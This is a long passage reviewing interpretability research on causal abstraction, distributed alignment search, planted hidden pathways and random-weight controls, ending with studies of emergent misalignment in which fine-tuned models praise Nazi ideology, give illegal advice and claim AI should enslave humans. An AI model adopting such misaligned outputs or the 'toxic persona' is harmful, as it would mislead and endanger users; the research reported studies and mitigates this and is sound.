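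- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed one after another. This holds for text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different states in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, some state would lead the network to each possible answer.
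- **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order of layers, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- **Correct answers.** Without any patch, the network solves the task.

A perfect match here means that the patched network always gives the algorithm's answer when the swapped values come from real inputs, including swaps of several variables at once.

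The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. Since each input produces a distinct state, φ can recode the states so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual output.

Suppose we replace one coordinate of the code for 1 + 3 + 5 with the corresponding coordinate for 4 + 5 + 6. No real input produces this mixed code, so we can define φ⁻¹ to send it to any unused state. The mixed code also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. For the algorithm that starts with a + b, we define φ⁻¹ to send the mixed code to a state that makes the network answer 14. Such a state exists because every answer is reachable. Small changes to the state leave the answer the same, so there are infinitely many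 such states, enough to give each mixed code its own.

For the rival algorithm that starts with b + c, we define a different φ⁻¹ that sends the mixed code to a state with the answer 12. Both algorithms then score 100% on the same network. These scores give us no reason to choose one algorithm over the other, because we did the addition when we built each map, and the network only has to be able to output 12 or 14.

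The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that a program could learn one from examples. Building one as the proof does requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

### What flexible maps learned in practice

To find out, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and trained them the way DAS trains its rotations. They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, using a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. Rotations matched the natural algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original DAS study. With the reversible networks, the match was almost perfect in every layer. Where the network appeared to compute the comparisons therefore depended on the kind of map.

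They then tried a network with random weights that had never trained on the task. The most flexible map still reached more than 80%.

The results were more extreme for language models. The task was to complete sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Only the 160- and 410-million-weight models had learned the task by the end of training, but models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random.

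In the largest model, a flexible map with eight layers gave an almost perfect match throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The score for rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy, as we would expect if rotations detect something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation intuitively appealing but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

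The theorem does not cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. They would also fail a test in which the source and base inputs are identical. The swap then changes nothing, whatever map the researchers use, so the network's output is the same as it would be without the swap. A network that gets ordinary inputs wrong therefore cannot have the algorithm as a causal abstraction, even if it scores 100% on pairs of different inputs. Reporting the network's unpatched accuracy next to the patched score would expose these cases.

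That check would not detect a wrong algorithm matched to a network that solves the task, which is the situation in the theorem. The experimental results for this situation are less alarming. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an odd algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. On the trained network, its score stayed around 50%, which is chance, even with the flexible map.

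A follow-up showed that this was because the map could memorise a small set of examples but not a large one. It reached over 99% on its own training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because the network placed inputs with the same pattern of "same" and "different" very close together. The information about the first object was probably still there, but hard to extract.

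They also repeated the language-model experiment with different names in the training and test sentences. The flexible map then scored poorly on the test sentences, so what it had learned was tied to particular names.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only rotations, which blocks the construction in the proof. But this restriction is justified only if networks store each relevant variable in a linear subspace of the internal state.

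Some evidence supports that assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard report no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. A rotation can still isolate some apparent counterexamples. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but a circle lies in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to capture it after a rotation. Small recurrent networks do provide an exception. When trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, they can encode each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector. Two symbols at different positions then share the same space, so no rotation can separate them.

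Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but can find variables it doesn't use if they allow every map. An older debate about probes raised a similar problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Researchers proposed measuring a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, or checking whether it could learn arbitrary labels, but never agreed on a solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also imitate a proposed variable by linking causally unrelated features, so requiring linearity is not a complete safeguard.

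### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and note that the problem is an old one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, physical objects implement computations that nobody would normally attribute to them. A common reply was that the object's causes and effects must mirror those of the computation. The theorem shows that even this requirement is easy to satisfy if we can redescribe the object however we like.

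They respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted translations and separating it from explanation. Even a contrived translation gives real control, since someone who has it can make the network answer as if S were 9. They are therefore willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense. But a true statement about implementation may explain very little, because we usually want an explanation to predict how a system will handle untried inputs or how it will change with further training.

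They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task. From the four objects, the circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer. It doesn't separately compute whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by defining a variable B₂ that is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. With B₂, we can describe the circuit as comparing each pair and then comparing the results. But if we intervene to change the result for the first pair while leaving B₂ alone, we also have to rewrite how the circuit computes D₂.

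Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to handle a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell whether two arrows match. We don't have that reason to expect success if she works like the circuit. Both descriptions fit the original task equally well, but they support different predictions about new items.

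The choice of algorithm also affects whether we can say that a network has made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If a network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match, an algorithm with that exception written into it would fit the network better than plain equality, and by that algorithm's standard the network never errs. To call the answer a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower interchange intervention accuracy.

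In this reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard concede the theorem's main point, that if the map is unrestricted, a perfect score is no evidence that a network uses one algorithm rather than another. They don't offer a general rule for choosing the permitted maps, and expect the right choice to vary between systems and tasks. They also overstate how hard the contrived maps were to learn. The maps for the algorithm that copies the first object were hard to learn, but those for untrained networks were quite successful.

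Their demand for generalisation is more useful because researchers can test it. In the experiment with new names, a flexible map failed such a test. Ordinary held-out data would not have revealed the failure, because the maps for untrained networks did well on new sentences with familiar names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variations of a task, such as the price question with amounts in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A lookup table built from the original prompts would give no reason to expect successful predictions on those variations.

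Technical restrictions help less. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own group of low-level variables and intervening on several variables at once, but acknowledges that these measures only reduce the problem. Intervening on several variables would not stop the construction of Sutter and colleagues, because their proof already allows for several swaps. Using separate groups would stop it if the groups had to consist of actual neurons, but that requirement would also rule out the rotations in DAS.

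### When a recoding keeps its causal meaning

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study the choice of map by assuming that researchers already have a correct abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They ask how much someone could recode the network's state without making that abstraction incorrect.

They prove that two kinds of change never break an abstraction built on the same blocks: any reversible recoding within a block, even a non-linear one, and any rearrangement of coordinates, as long as the record of which coordinates belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other recoding, unless it combines these two, breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

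For example, suppose the binary variables x₁ and x₂ each form a block. We replace x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and keep x₂ as y₂. This recoding loses no information, but x₁ = 0 now means that y₁ and y₂ are equal. An intervention that sets x₁ to 0 therefore has to copy the current value of y₂ into y₁, instead of setting one block to a fixed value. We also need both new variables to determine x₁.

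In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on synthetic data with two known concepts. They changed one concept by editing its block in a reference model, then transferred the edit to other models. The decoded results were close to the correct ones, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. However, only four of the ten other models reconstructed the data well enough to be included. The researchers also knew the true concept values and used an architecture that matched how they had generated the data.

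This result does not answer the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, because it takes the correct blocks and the abstraction as given, and an unrestricted map can produce a false match when researchers search for them. It does suggest that non-linearity alone is the wrong thing to forbid, because once the blocks are correct, a complicated code within one block does no harm, whereas mixing information between blocks can. But researchers can't forbid all mixing between neurons, because DAS has to undo the network's own mixing. They still need independent evidence about which combinations of neurons form the network's own variables.

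### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, without specifying what that algorithm is. They agree that a successful alignment is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs a proposed algorithm.

The method makes variants of each of the two networks by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if this is always true and 1 if it is true half the time. The method treats two networks with a score of 1 as running the same algorithm.

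Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged only 0.01, so the method also detected broader similarities between algorithms.

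They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But to use the method, they must already know which parts of a network matter for the task. The method also measures similarity linearly, so two networks that run the same algorithm but represent information with different curved shapes could look unrelated.

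## Checks on whether internal experiments measure the network or the method

A high DAS score may mean that the network stores a variable in the patched direction, or that training found another way to force the answer. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows how misleading unrestricted maps can be, but even a single straight direction, about the simplest possible map, can mislead researchers.

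### Learned directions against whole-state patching

On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, patching one direction found by DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole internal state. This is odd, because the whole state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. They use whole-state patching as a reference because it involves no training and only copies what the network computed on the source input.

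Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the outcome with respect to the state. If the outcome is roughly linear over this distance, patching the whole state changes it by w·Δ. Patching only a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d to the state, so it changes the outcome by (w·d)(d·Δ). For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

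Σ (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·Δ) = w·Δ

If the whole state has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the remaining directions must have a combined effect of about −2.

That −2 can arise without a mechanism in the network that opposes the answer. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the inputs differ only in the first, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w adds (0.854, 0.354) to the state, for an effect of 1.207. This effect exceeds 1 because the patch also changes the second coordinate, which was the same for both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207 only because it moves that coordinate the opposite way.

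Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested whether the training objective causes the excess. In fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, they patched the final state, from which the model computes its scores. Replacing that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which gives an exact reference. They trained DAS from the same random starting directions with different objectives. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability of the new answer. A squared-error objective instead penalises any departure from the effect of replacing the input.

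With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With squared error, the median effect was within 3% of the whole-state effect, as expected from an objective that trains the direction to match it. The same network can produce both results, so a larger effect is not evidence that DAS has isolated the variable better. Matching the whole-state effect does not show that the squared-error direction is the right one either.

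The excess also appeared in earlier layers. The researchers compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one film review, patching the whole state of "cherished" at layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the DAS direction moved it by 86%. Most of that difference arose because the DAS patch made the last token attend more strongly to "cherished". When the researchers held all later attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect fell to 9%.

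They recommend a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger result.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose.
3. If the reference shows no detectable effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

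They also suggest repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair. It compares only effect sizes, so a wrong direction with a modest effect can still pass.

### States the network never reaches

A patch combines parts of two states, which may produce a state that no input would. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Later layers never processed such a state in training, and it may activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

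In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a case of this kind, which they called an interpretability illusion. One part of the state varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, while another part would affect the output but never varies. Patching a direction halfway between the two carries the variation from the first part into the second, which changes the answer through a route that the network does not use. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an example from the 2023 experiments on the sentences about John and Mary, where patching one direction in an MLP reduced the margin between the names by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP output increased it by 8%.

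Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, arguing that a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to everything that later layers ignore, so the network may still use a direction that includes an ignored part. Comparing effect sizes cannot settle the dispute. In a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state. In the John and Mary experiments, a direction that they defended as faithful reduced the margin by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

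Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods produced unnatural states: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

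Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the state doesn't change what the layer computes. If later layers use only the sign of a value, a patch that sets it to 2 has the same effect as one that sets it to 5. But whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher claims. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still change what the intermediate layers compute, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

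To show how a departure can do harm, Grant and colleagues built a small network that labels an input A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. The third unit is active only if

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ > 0

This sum is 0 for both natural A states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and negative for both natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. This turns on only the third unit and changes the label to A. A researcher who looked only at the label would conclude that the patch had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A. For the second B state, the same patch changes the label through the first unit, which natural A inputs do activate. Whether a vector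 changes the label through the network's usual mechanism can therefore depend on the input.

They also extended the example so that the patch gives label A in some contexts and an unrelated label, C, in others. Testing the patch only in the first kind of context would not reveal the problem.

To partly remedy this, Grant and colleagues added to DAS a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when the patched states are closer to natural ones.

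### Planted pathways

In an ordinary network, we don't know which successful patches worked by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model gives its usual answers. A patch that pushes x further along u switches the unit on, which can then push the answer one way or the other. To find out whether a patch depended on the planted units, the researchers switched them off and repeated it.

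The experiments used two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". Three of the four kinds of planted pathway push individual neurons outside their usual range. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only the combination is unnatural. The table shows the percentage of DAS successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers.

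| Model | Gender, out-of-range pathways | Gender, in-range pathways | Verb number, out-of-range pathways | Verb number, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

DAS used the planted pathway most when it was easy to use. Liu and Chen chose the strength of the pathways and designed half of the units to push towards an expected answer where possible. The percentages therefore indicate how readily training exploits an existing shortcut, not how often such shortcuts occur in real models.

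Measuring a patched state's distance from natural states did not identify the false successes. On the gender task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because patches that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than patches that worked through the model's own pathway. This is a problem for any remedy that only keeps patched states close to natural ones.

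A better test is to examine the later layers. Liu and Chen reran each patch while holding later MLP neurons within their range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. When they compared a randomly chosen false success with a randomly chosen genuine one, this measure ranked the false one as more suspicious 82–100% of the time for out-of-range pathways. It did much worse for in-range pathways, and was below chance on Qwen's gender task.

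In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of any standard kind relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exceptions came from a form of DAS that wasn't allowed to use the model's main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successful patches this form of DAS made on verb number depended on out-of-range activity.

The low figure for standard patches is reassuring only about some pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of false successes through out-of-range pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The threshold also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss pathways through attention, which carried much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

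In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers made distributed alignment search (DAS) more reliable. On the gender task with out-of-range pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that used those pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the researchers barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes were still false.

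### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes how a patch can produce a false match without a silent pathway, by linking two directions that the network uses, or at least contains, but does not connect. One direction separates the inputs, and the other steers the output.

The first example uses a rule that English does not have, in which a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are". Suppose the first coordinate of a state records gender, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above it. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1).

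A rotation of the kind DAS learns can align an axis with the diagonal between the two coordinates. Patching the man's sentence along that axis, with the woman's as the source, gives (0, 0), which only just reaches the boundary. A linear map that can also stretch the space can turn the gender difference of 2 into a shift of 2 × (1, 2), which moves the state to (1, 3), well inside the plural region. This patch changes the verb based on the subject's gender, although gender has no effect on the verb in the unpatched network.

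The researchers found such a feature in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They also proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another direction reliably steers the output. A similar theorem for pure rotations needs stricter conditions.

The gender rule is obviously wrong, and the model's unpatched accuracy shows this, since the model writes "is" after a woman. The second example is more serious because the model does solve the task. To add 27 and 64, it might compute 7 + 4, carry the 1, and add it to the tens. The benchmark MIB proposed the carry as a plausible internal variable of Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations did not find it, but the slightly more flexible map found directions that changed the answer by 10, as predicted.

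Two tests suggest that the match is false. When the researchers removed the two directions, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This result isn't decisive alone, because later layers can compensate for a loss. The researchers also moved states to every part of the plane formed by the two directions and recorded the answers. In a control task on subject-verb agreement, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural verbs. In the addition task, problems with and without a carry lay along one diagonal, on opposite sides of a central region where the answer didn't change. The answer changed only when the researchers moved the states along the other diagonal. The model did not appear to use the carry information in these directions to add 10, although the carry could be read from them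 and moving states within the plane could add 10.

Both directions can be active on ordinary inputs, so the model may reach the patched state naturally on other text. Tests for unnatural states could therefore miss it.

### Untrained networks and uncertain estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions by a standard analysis. They had run a great many tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues use the story to argue for running interpretability methods on networks that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

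p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing in every layer, but in no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers.

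A variant keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them. In a small Pythia model, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained significantly more than the random ones, which is evidence that its layers add geographic information beyond what the word vectors contain.

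A random network is a useful control for causal methods too. CausalGym found that DAS produced an effect even in an untrained model with random weights. But a larger effect in a trained network than in an untrained one shows only that training matters somewhere, not that the trained network uses the particular place under study. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore want a reference at each place.

Méloux and colleagues also recommend treating an explanation as an estimate with a margin of error. An interchange intervention accuracy of 90% on 100 test pairs has a margin of about six percentage points from the choice of pairs alone. The random start of the search and the choice of layer add to that margin. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reported that patching one direction in Pythia-1.4B reached 109.8% of the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got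 114.7%. Once they allowed for the choice of layer, the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so patching the direction may not have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

Noise can also hide a real relationship. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from the output of each attention head in turn and ranked the heads by the change in loss on two separate halves of the test texts. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.80 in GPT-2, but only 0.42 and 0.53 in two Pythia models. If a property of the heads failed to predict these effects in Pythia, noise could be the reason.

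### Several explanations for the same evidence

More data cannot show which explanation is right if several fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets either unit to 0, the other still reproduces every answer. A alone, B alone, and A and B together therefore all pass the test as the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

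When X = 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. The circuit that contains only B gives 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. Interchange interventions make changes of this kind, so they can distinguish explanations that ablation cannot. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish all the candidate explanations.

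The backup heads in GPT-2 small raise the same difficulty. Researchers can measure the effect of one head precisely and still be wrong to call that head *the* place where the model copies a name. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations the evidence allows instead of picking one arbitrarily.

### What to report, and which findings hold up

A researcher should first say whether the claim is that a patch can control the behaviour or that the network itself produces the behaviour that way. For control, it is enough that the patch works reliably in the contexts that matter. A claim about the network's own mechanism needs more evidence:

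- **A reference at the same place.** The report should give the whole-state effect beside the learned one, and the network's accuracy without any patch.
- **A test of the route.** It should state how much of the effect remains when attention is fixed and later neurons stay within their natural range. A planted pathway can show what this test is able to detect.
- **Controls with random weights.** Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. For a probe, researchers can often randomise part of a network or rotate its states at little cost.
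- **Uncertainty and alternatives.** Intervals should cover the test pairs, the random starts and the choice of layer. The report should also name other explanations that pass the same tests.

By these standards, the early experiments that patched whole components hold up fairly well. The GPT-2 pronoun study and the John and Mary work did not train a direction to produce the answer, so a training objective cannot have inflated their effects. Liu and Chen examined full-state patches in unmodified models on pronouns, verb number and the John and Mary task, and found none that relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The heads that Wang and colleagues found are still good evidence of a mechanism that is sufficient for the John and Mary task, though they don't show that it is the only one. The tracing of facts such as the location of the Space Needle is less secure in this respect, because it adds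 noise and so starts from an unnatural state.

The concept swaps in Claude also avoid the problem of a training objective, because the J-lens vectors come from average derivatives. Some swaps may still have produced unnatural states, but that would not easily explain why replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author the model named and not the language it wrote in.

Findings that rest on DAS need more caution. In the experiment where Alpaca checks whether a price lies between two limits, Grant and colleagues moved the patched states closer to natural ones without losing accuracy. The result therefore passes one further test, but this does not rule out a hidden pathway. On CausalGym, Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed a published account of how information moves through Pythia-1B in sentences with words such as "ever". They did not confirm that DAS locates variables better than other methods,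 because its lead over them was about as large as the amount by which it exceeded whole-state patching.

DAS's first place in the MIB benchmark may partly reflect a greater ability to force the answer. MIB mostly scores accuracy rather than effect size, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than the whole-state patch at more than half of the locations where its effect was inflated.

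## Studies that link training, internal states and behaviour

Some studies intervene on both the training data and the model's internal states to trace how the data affect behaviour through those states. Patching a trained model can show that an internal state affects the output, but not how training produced that state. Retraining on altered data can show that the data affect behaviour without identifying the internal states involved.

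Testing each link separately does not show that training changes the behaviour mainly through the internal state being studied. Fine-tuning may strengthen a direction slightly, and a large artificial increase along that direction may produce the behaviour, even if the training data affect the behaviour mainly through other changes in the model. A better test is to fine-tune the model, reset the state to its value before fine-tuning, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This measures the direct effect described in the nurse example, except that the training changes instead of the prompt.

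### Insecure code and its controls

In February 2025, a group led by Jan Betley reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original experiment and adds new ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, a judge model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, and 0% of the original GPT-4o's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was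 about 50%.

Three control arms narrow down the cause, and none of them produced similar misalignment:

- **Secure code.** The training was very similar, but the code had no flaws. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough.
- **Harmful requests.** These models learned to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests, so their misalignment is not just a loss of refusals.
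- **Insecure code on request.** The answers contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The flawed code is therefore not enough either.

Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters. This is plausible, but the request for flawed code changes the apparent intent and also makes such code the correct answer and gives the model a cue for when to write it.

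The teaching control has not worked in every study. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both versions. After training on the insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version, which if anything reverses the expected order. A more sensitive measure showed the expected difference. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code shifted probability towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the teaching version did.

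Misalignment rates also depend on the test. Nadaf notes that the original 20% falls to 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. "Misalignment" therefore covers several outcomes, which may have different internal causes.

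### Features that carry a persona

The control arms manipulate the data and measure behaviour, without examining the states in between. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for those states in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder that had learned 2.1 million directions, or features. The search had three steps:

1. Run the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and rank the features by how much their activity rose.
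2. Steer the original model along each of the top 1,000 features and see which ones produce misaligned answers.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models the opposite way and see whether they improve.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, but not in those trained on bad legal information.

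Wang and colleagues changed the training data and observed the feature, then changed the feature and observed the behaviour. They did not measure how much of the data's effect on behaviour passes through the feature. Subtracting a vector does not return the feature to its level before training, and may push it well below that. The incomplete suppression after training on legal data suggests that the data also affects behaviour in other ways, although it may also be because the researchers limited the steering strength to keep the answers coherent.

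Different features affected different behaviours. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. This fits the varied profiles that Domingues and colleagues found.

The internal change can also appear before the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could serve as an early warning, but the experiment varied only the data, so it does not show that the early rise in activity causes the later misalignment.

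OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines features that became less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens an assistant's answer. Strengthening it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1%, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. But steering the original model away from many of these features did little to make it misaligned. The paper calls them protective, in contrast to persona features, which actively drive misalignment.

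Restoring the assistant feature is a promising remedy, but it provides weaker evidence about the cause. Aspirin, for example, lowers a fever that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. The feature's activity fell during fine-tuning, so its loss may have contributed, but this experiment does not show by how much.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They picked 126 features by their descriptions, and 25 of them caused misalignment when strengthened. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice reached at most 35%. This is evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, but the intervention went beyond what fine-tuning did. The features whose activity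 rose most during fine-tuning were not the ones with the strongest steering effects, so how much training changes a feature is a poor guide to how much that feature affects behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also investigated where the features came from by searching a million web documents for those that activated each feature most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and manipulation. This part of the study is only observational because the models had already finished their original training. The web documents were also a stand-in for the models' training data, which is undisclosed.

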